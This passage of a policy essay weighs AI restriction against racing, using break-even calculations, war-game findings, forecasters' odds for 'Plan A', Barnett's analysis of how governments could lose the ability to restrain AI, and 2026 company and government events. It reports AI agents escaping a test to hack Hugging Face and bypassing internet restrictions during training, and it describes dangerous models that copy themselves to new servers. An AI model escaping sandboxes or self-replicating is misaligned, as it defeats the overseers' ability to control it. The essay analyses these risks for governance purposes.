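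The value of r is just as uncertain. In Gan's simulations, a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe, compared with 80% in a race, if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the second country carries on and its systems remain dangerous, the risk is 79% with a pause and 99% in a race. With the same chance of collapse, the formula allows a loss of about 65% of a good future's value in the first case and roughly 90% in the second. The allowed loss is larger in the second case because the pause makes survival about 21 times as likely, compared with less than five times in the first. The ratio between the two chances of survival therefore matters more than the size of the remaining risk.

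### What happens if the restriction goes wrong?

The formula assumes that a failed agreement leaves the world no worse off. That may be too generous, because Plan A builds up computing power that would make a later race faster. In the optimistic case, if a collapse raised the race's risk from 25% to more than about 41%, restriction would be the worse choice even if delay caused no loss. In the pessimistic case, restriction would still be worthwhile even if every collapse ended in catastrophe, as long as the loss from delay was below 20%. People should therefore worry most about a failed restriction if they think the original race would probably go well.

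An agreement to delay AI could also become permanent. Bostrom notes that each time a launch date arrived, leaders might decide to wait a little longer. Competition would probably stop companies from waiting like this, but a single international authority would have no rival. In the optimistic case, if delay had no other downside, a 10% chance of a permanent ban would just cancel the advantage of restriction for someone who valued life under the ban at 3% of a good future with AI. That 3% is about the ratio of Bostrom's 40 years to 1,400. Someone who thought ordinary human life was half as good as that future would still choose restriction, so the dispute over permanent bans is largely about how good the world already is.

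Few comparisons give a number for the chance that restriction itself causes tyranny or war. The formula can include both as a chance that restriction ends in a disaster that leaves the future worth nothing. If delay reduces the future's value by 8%, restriction is still the better choice in the optimistic case only if the chance of such a disaster is below about 1.5%. In the pessimistic case, the limit is 37%. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war "low" and the risk of lock-in "mid", but these ratings can't be compared with the limits because either word could mean 1% or 20%.

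Bostrom gives the fullest list of ways in which a pause could backfire, though without probabilities. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause when it would matter. An exemption for national security could move AI into military projects with less public oversight, and a recession could make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He considers a pause by a leading company alone less dangerous, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A tightly enforced global ban avoids the military exemption but is the most likely to become permanent or develop into a totalitarian system. The arrangements that offer the longest protection are therefore among those he fears most.

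Races can also produce tyranny. Suppose that in the optimistic case a quarter of the surviving unrestricted futures ended in a lasting dictatorship worth nothing, and that a restriction prevented this whenever it held. The acceptable loss from delay would then rise from 9% to about 24%. A comparison has to include political disasters on both sides, and whether they strengthen or weaken the case for restriction depends on figures that nobody has estimated well.

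### How the set-up of a comparison favours one side

Many comparisons assume good conditions for one future and bad conditions for the other. Plan A assumes a wise American government, and RAND assumes safe AI agents. Both assumptions are reasonable for their own purposes. But it is misleading to compare Plan A's orderly 2030s with a reckless race, or RAND's rich Agent World with a restricted world, as if the two were equally likely to go as described.

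A fairer comparison would assume the same government in both futures. An administration careful enough to run joint inspections for ten years might also have supervised AI companies well without a treaty, and one too careless to supervise companies would probably run a treaty poorly. As supporters of restriction can point out, a treaty does change leaders' incentives, because even a careful president in a race has to worry about the rival. The comparison should credit the treaty only with the benefit of removing that rivalry.

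Comparisons also omit options, such as governments leaving AI development unrestricted but spending much more on making it safe. The slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) list a paper on how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk. If spending could cut p from 0.75 to 0.50 without any delay, a restriction would have to offer more than a 50% chance of a good future to be the better choice. In the pessimistic example, it offers 43% even before counting the harm from delay. Spending would also improve the restriction's figures, since some of the same research would help if the agreement collapsed, but comparing a treaty only with doing nothing makes the treaty look better than it should.

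Alexander makes a similar demand of opponents of restriction in *Introducing Plan A*, telling them to consider what the government would otherwise do once an AI crisis became obvious, and whether that would serve them better. Someone who rejects a treaty in favour of calm, lightly regulated progress assumes that governments wouldn't respond to a crisis with hurried bans or a military takeover of the AI labs.

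Precise models can make these choices hard to notice. Bostrom says his results don't by themselves support any policy. Critics, including the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Full speed ahead*, have still read the paper as a case for acceleration. Häggström calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and, at 58, believes the race towards superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Bostrom recommends being ready to pause near the end, so he isn't calling for a race without limits. But many of his examples favour a faster approach, and a company could quote them without mentioning the pause.

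Häggström's objection is partly about who gets to take the risk. A heart patient can weigh the danger and refuse the operation, but a company or government that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people without asking most of them. Defenders of speed can answer that a ban also decides for everybody, including patients who would have accepted the risk. But extinction is permanent, while people can usually reverse a delay later, though that won't help those who die in the meantime.

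### Dangers that AI might have averted

Restricting AI could lead to more deaths if AI would have prevented other disasters. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying AI tends to lower total existential risk if AI is more dangerous than all other existential threats combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous. McAleese is particularly concerned about synthetic biology and machines that build things molecule by molecule, since both may become more dangerous while AI is delayed.

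The effect can be large. A background danger of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, which hardly matters in either of the break-even examples. At 1% a year it adds up to almost 10%, enough to cancel the benefit of restriction in the optimistic case. These figures assume that superintelligence would remove the danger as soon as it arrived. If it took another ten years to make the world safe, the delay would still add ten years of danger, but an unrestricted world would also be exposed for ten years longer than calculated here.

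Supporters of restriction can reasonably reply that AI also creates some of these dangers. Bostrom himself thinks that systems just short of superintelligence could help more people make biological weapons, put large numbers of autonomous drones in the air or provoke a major war. He expects any sudden change in death rates at that stage to be an increase, because new medicines need years of trials and weapons don't. He sees this as a reason to keep a late pause short, while MIRI would see it as a reason to stop before such systems exist.

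A limit on AI capabilities would be worst if it allowed systems that can design a pandemic but blocked those that can stop one. Governments could reduce this problem by restricting general systems while letting defensive tools advance, but this would be hard in biology because designing medicines overlaps with designing toxins.

Medical tools could also weaken the case against delay. Suppose narrow AI or ordinary medicine made people confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. Bostrom calculates that waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then add about as much to people's risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. By his standard of helping people already alive, a restricted world that made such a breakthrough could reasonably wait for decades.

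## How likely is a restricted world?

Whoever writes a scenario decides what its governments do, so a story in which the United States and China cooperate is weak evidence that they would. Role-playing games are a somewhat better test because the players make their own choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he hopes policymakers will move on from written scenarios to war games, in which someone's job is to make the plan fail. He cites a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and destroyed the attackers. The planners dismissed this result because they thought the Americans didn't know the attack was coming, but the Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle.

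### What players do when they choose for themselves

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) provide the longest record of such games about AI in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Between September 2020 and July 2024, they ran 43 sessions of a tabletop game called Intelligence Rising, each lasting about four and a half hours on average. Players play governments and companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, and compete for researchers, compute and data as they try to build what the game calls radically transformative AI.

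Players found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when a government nationalised its companies or formed a partnership with them. Nationalisation was easier for China and partnership for the United States. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to trust one another afterwards, and deception was common. Companies told governments how much they cared about safety but often neglected it internally. Stealing a rival's models or algorithms was among the most common moves in the game.

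Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at about the same time. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the leader using its lead to work on safety, because it may not have one. The players also tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

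Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. They also came to think that the best outcomes often require an agreement that guarantees each government's autonomy, whatever its ideology. With such a guarantee, they could even accept China "winning" the race. This suggests that a limit on AI may be easier to agree on if each side also promises not to use AI to overthrow the other.

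These findings are more useful for showing how agreements go wrong than how often they do, and they can't be turned into a probability. They come from an independent expert's interviews with the three lead facilitators, and words like "usually" and "often" in their answers are impressions. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks, and it starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show whether a race would happen in the first place. Players lose nothing if their talks fail, which may make them bolder than real leaders, but they also have no voters, generals or shareholders to satisfy. American players had trouble switching even between presidents of different parties, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders deserves little weight.

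In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister, held a one-day exercise for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The participants considered five possible situations in 2030 and what governments should do about each, but didn't have to negotiate a deal. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the result in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

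| Situation in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI has stalled near its present level | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but below human level, and users mostly control it | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War at machine speed | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
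| One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Superintelligence that nobody can control | Extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

A ban is needed only in the last situation, but nobody can be sure in advance whether people could control a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend preventing any country or company from building superintelligence, or even AI of roughly human ability, until the risk is judged tolerable through a legitimate process. Their proposal is stricter than Plan A, which permits AI at the level of top human experts in 2035.

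They think avoiding the worst dangers will probably take cooperation between all the governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. If the United States and China are unwilling, other countries should prepare agreements that the two could join later. The exercise shows that officials of a middle-sized power will discuss a worldwide ban seriously, but not that Canada supports one, since the report doesn't necessarily reflect the participants' views. The organisers also chose the situations to draw attention to neglected dangers, not because those situations were likely.

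### The odds that Plan A's authors give

Five of Plan A's six authors have estimated how likely the United States is to take each of several courses of action. Hamamoto reports their ranges, along with Eli Lifland's median estimates of how each course would turn out if the government attempted it starting in early 2029.

| Course | Odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
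|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI (Plan B) | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| Slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| Slowdown by the leading company (Plan C) | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| Race (Plan D) | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

All five think a race is the most likely outcome. Larsen gives it 50%, Dean and Kokotajlo 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. Dave Friedman's essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the same range for Plan A as Hamamoto does. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it". These people would like Plan A to happen, so their low figures are more believable than high ones would be.

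A restricted world is more likely than Plan A alone, because domestic regulation is also a restriction. Each of the five gives the two courses a combined probability between 11% and 40%. An indefinite halt would add to that total, but the estimates count it under "other" and give no separate figure. Domestic regulation only has to slow development by two months to count, and a long restriction is much less likely. The project estimates a 48% chance that Plan A would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which leaves a 2% to 8% chance that Plan A happens and then lasts a decade without either.

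The odds can also change quickly. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the interviewer at Lawfare, Kokotajlo then raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for a race from 30% to 20%. Most of those 10 points therefore went to outcomes other than Plan A. None of these figures can be very firm if one incident can cut the estimate for the leading outcome by a third.

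Plan A can be worth pursuing even if it is unlikely. By Lifland's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from a race to Plan A would raise humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover by almost half a point. The gain is smaller for Greenblatt, who thinks there is a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover even in a race. The authors' estimates of that chance under Plan A range from 70% to 81%, so with Greenblatt's estimate for a race, each point moved would add between 0.15 and 0.26 points. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

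### Does Plan A assume the politics it needs?

Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. His main point is that the United States and China could both fear losing control of AI and still not agree on who keeps the technological lead, sets the limits, inspects military sites and gets the gains.

Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If he is right, there may be no terms that both governments would sign, even with better inspection.

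He also objects to the idea that Chinese leaders will change their minds once they understand how powerful AI could become. They might understand this and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI inside an international system that exposes their research. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security. A reader who responded to the AI Futures Project's announcement made a similar complaint about American politicians. In his view, Plan A assumes that by 2028 they will have accepted that AI policy and China policy are inseparable, while most of them see the two as unrelated.

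An American president who fully agreed with the plan would still have difficulty carrying it out. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property disputes, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control parts of the chip supply and would want something in return for their help. Canada and Mongolia might not want to host data centres designed mainly to be easy to seize. Friedman adds that Plan A allows about three years to go from early prototypes to worldwide inspection, although the project itself says work on several essential systems hasn't started or is behind schedule.

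Even governments willing to restrict AI would disagree about particular cases. The AI Futures Project imagines a Chinese company that in 2031 gets promising results with AI that keeps learning while in use. The economic value would be enormous. But inspectors approve a model by studying it before release, and their findings might not apply if it gains new abilities afterwards. A critic complained that the plan contains no procedure for settling such a dispute between governments.

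Friedman would start much smaller. Governments could notify each other of large projects, admit inspectors to declared civilian data centres, agree on tests for a few catastrophic abilities, set up crisis hotlines and keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The United States could relax some export controls in return. Each step would be reversible, and Plan A would be a distant possibility at the end. This seems more achievable, but it may be too slow, because hotlines and notifications won't stop AI companies if they automate their own research in 2028 or 2030.

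Kokotajlo envisions cooperation less formal than a grand treaty. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he compared it to the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when the two governments' staffs were constantly in touch while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. The alliance shows that rivals can work closely without trusting each other. But both countries were already at war with Germany, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast that many leaders don't accept.

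Friedman's argument about bargaining is strongest if leaders believe someone can win the race. If everyone is likely to lose control, a lead is worth much less, and giving it up is a smaller concession. Richard Ngo has criticised Plan A on this point, saying it strengthens a harmful story about a race with China when it should deny that anyone can win. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. He said the team had used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms.

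Supporters also reply more generally that a plan has to exist before the crisis that makes it possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* reports this as a common finding of its research on advanced AI. The AI Futures Project considers Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", though it doesn't predict it. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander wants people to use the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* answers the claim that the plan will never happen with "Not with that attitude", and tells doubters to work out an alternative.

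These are good reasons to write a plan, but Friedman may still be right about its chances. The reasons also hold only if the political will arrives before AI has become too widespread to restrain, because after that even a well-prepared plan will be useless.

### How governments could lose the choice

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He starts from the restrictions in the draft agreement he wrote with Scher and colleagues at MIRI. He identifies fifteen developments that would make those restrictions unworkable, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

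| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Too many untracked chips; chip production spreads | Cheating defeats the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI | Training across scattered sites; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one, releases it, or lets loose one that can survive by itself | | |
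| Politics | | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries | Company lobbying; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

The most important of these is the creation of a dangerous model, because training is much easier to control than use. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, monitoring the big data centres would no longer be enough, and governments would have to watch small clusters all over the world.

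Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem. The largest freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and earn money to pay for them, stopping it might require measures as extreme as shutting down the internet. Barnett thinks even that might not work.

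He defines a dangerous model broadly, as any system that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. AI that automates AI research therefore counts as dangerous, even if it is harmless in every other way. It would also make restrictions on human researchers far less effective, since the research could continue without them.

This creates a conflict with Plan A, which keeps AI at the level of top human experts for five years and publishes the algorithms behind it. If that agreement collapsed, governments probably could not switch to MIRI's halt, because the systems the halt is meant to prevent would already be running in several countries. A halt leaves Plan A available later, so people who are unsure which they prefer have a reason to delay the most capable systems, although delay has its own drawbacks.

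Better algorithms can close the window more gradually. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, which is the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. The high end is sixtyfold. If a model now takes 100,000 chips to train, developers could train an equally capable one on 100 chips after a little over six years at the low rate, or about 20 months at the high rate. Governments would have time to negotiate a treaty at the low rate, but barely enough to draft one at the high rate.

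Discussing a treaty could make it harder to verify, because a state that expects a ban has a reason to stockpile chips in secret now. Voters may oppose limits on improving AI once they rely on it for work, medical advice or companionship. A war between the United States and China could rule out an agreement for years, even if both governments feared AI.

Barnett thinks governments can keep the option of restricting AI without giving up much. They could locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, pay for research into monitoring, and require companies to report dangerous abilities. The United States and China could exchange information about their data centres. None of this would stop anyone from training a model, but it would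 somewhat disadvantage buyers who want their own hardware and countries that want their own chip industry.

Barnett argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is reasonable, but it applies equally well in any year, so it doesn't show how urgent the matter is in 2026 or whether the window is still open. The window also closes at different times for different restrictions. Once models had been widely copied, MIRI's halt would no longer be possible, but governments could still require licences for the largest new systems or limit the number of chips. Barnett is mostly describing how the world could lose the strictest option, which is the one his institute favours.

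### What companies and governments did in 2026

In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to set a deliberate pace for automating AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic then more or less endorsed the letter, and he took this as a sign that the companies no longer wanted an unrestrained race.

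Some companies did slow down in the next two months. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Path to Astra*, says it stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic (August 2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reports pausing its riskier training exercises for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, quotes the company's promise to pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

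Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and finally cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that.

Governments did less to slow development. Axios reported that the United States and China would hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). On 26 September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms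 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

| Event | Does it bind anyone? | Who checks? | Does it limit AI's abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No | Nobody | No, it asks the government to act |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | No, each company can end its own | The companies themselves | Yes, temporarily |
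| Amodei's proposal | Two companies, by their own promise to admit evaluators | The evaluators, once they are in place | No |
| US–China dialogue | Only to hold talks | There is no limit to check | No |
| White House accord | Not legally | Outside auditors, for internal controls | No |
| Trump's refusal to brake | It is a statement of policy | – | No, it rejects a limit |

The pauses are the only items in the table that held AI back, and they don't amount to a restricted world because no state imposed them. OpenAI decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and if a competitor carries on in the meantime, each further week of waiting puts OpenAI at a greater disadvantage. Still, the pauses are evidence that companies in a race can stop. They resemble what Plan A calls a slowdown by the leading company, to which it gave a 10–20% chance.

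The talks with China are modest, but they are weak evidence against the reader's view that politicians would treat AI and China as separate subjects, since the two governments connected them well before 2028. The talks are also close to what Friedman recommends as a first step. If the incident channel works, later negotiators can build on it, but neither government has yet offered to give anything up.

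Trump's statements are the clearest evidence against an early Plan A. Concern about superintelligence has reached his administration, since Axios reports that Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, but it hasn't persuaded Trump to seek a limit. Plan A doesn't require his support, because in the story his successor makes the decision in 2029. His record is also more mixed than his speeches. In June his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, a firmer restriction on a company than anything in the table. A government that opposes restrictions in general may still impose them suddenly in a particular case.

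The year's events therefore suggest that restrictions are more likely to begin domestically, after an accident, than through a treaty with China. Kokotajlo has moved in this direction too. According to Hamamoto, he told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies spend around half of their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race considerably. Such a rule would bind the companies and slow the growth of AI's abilities, and inspectors could enforce it by checking how the chips are used. The US could adopt it without China's agreement, though until 2029 Trump would probably have to sign it.
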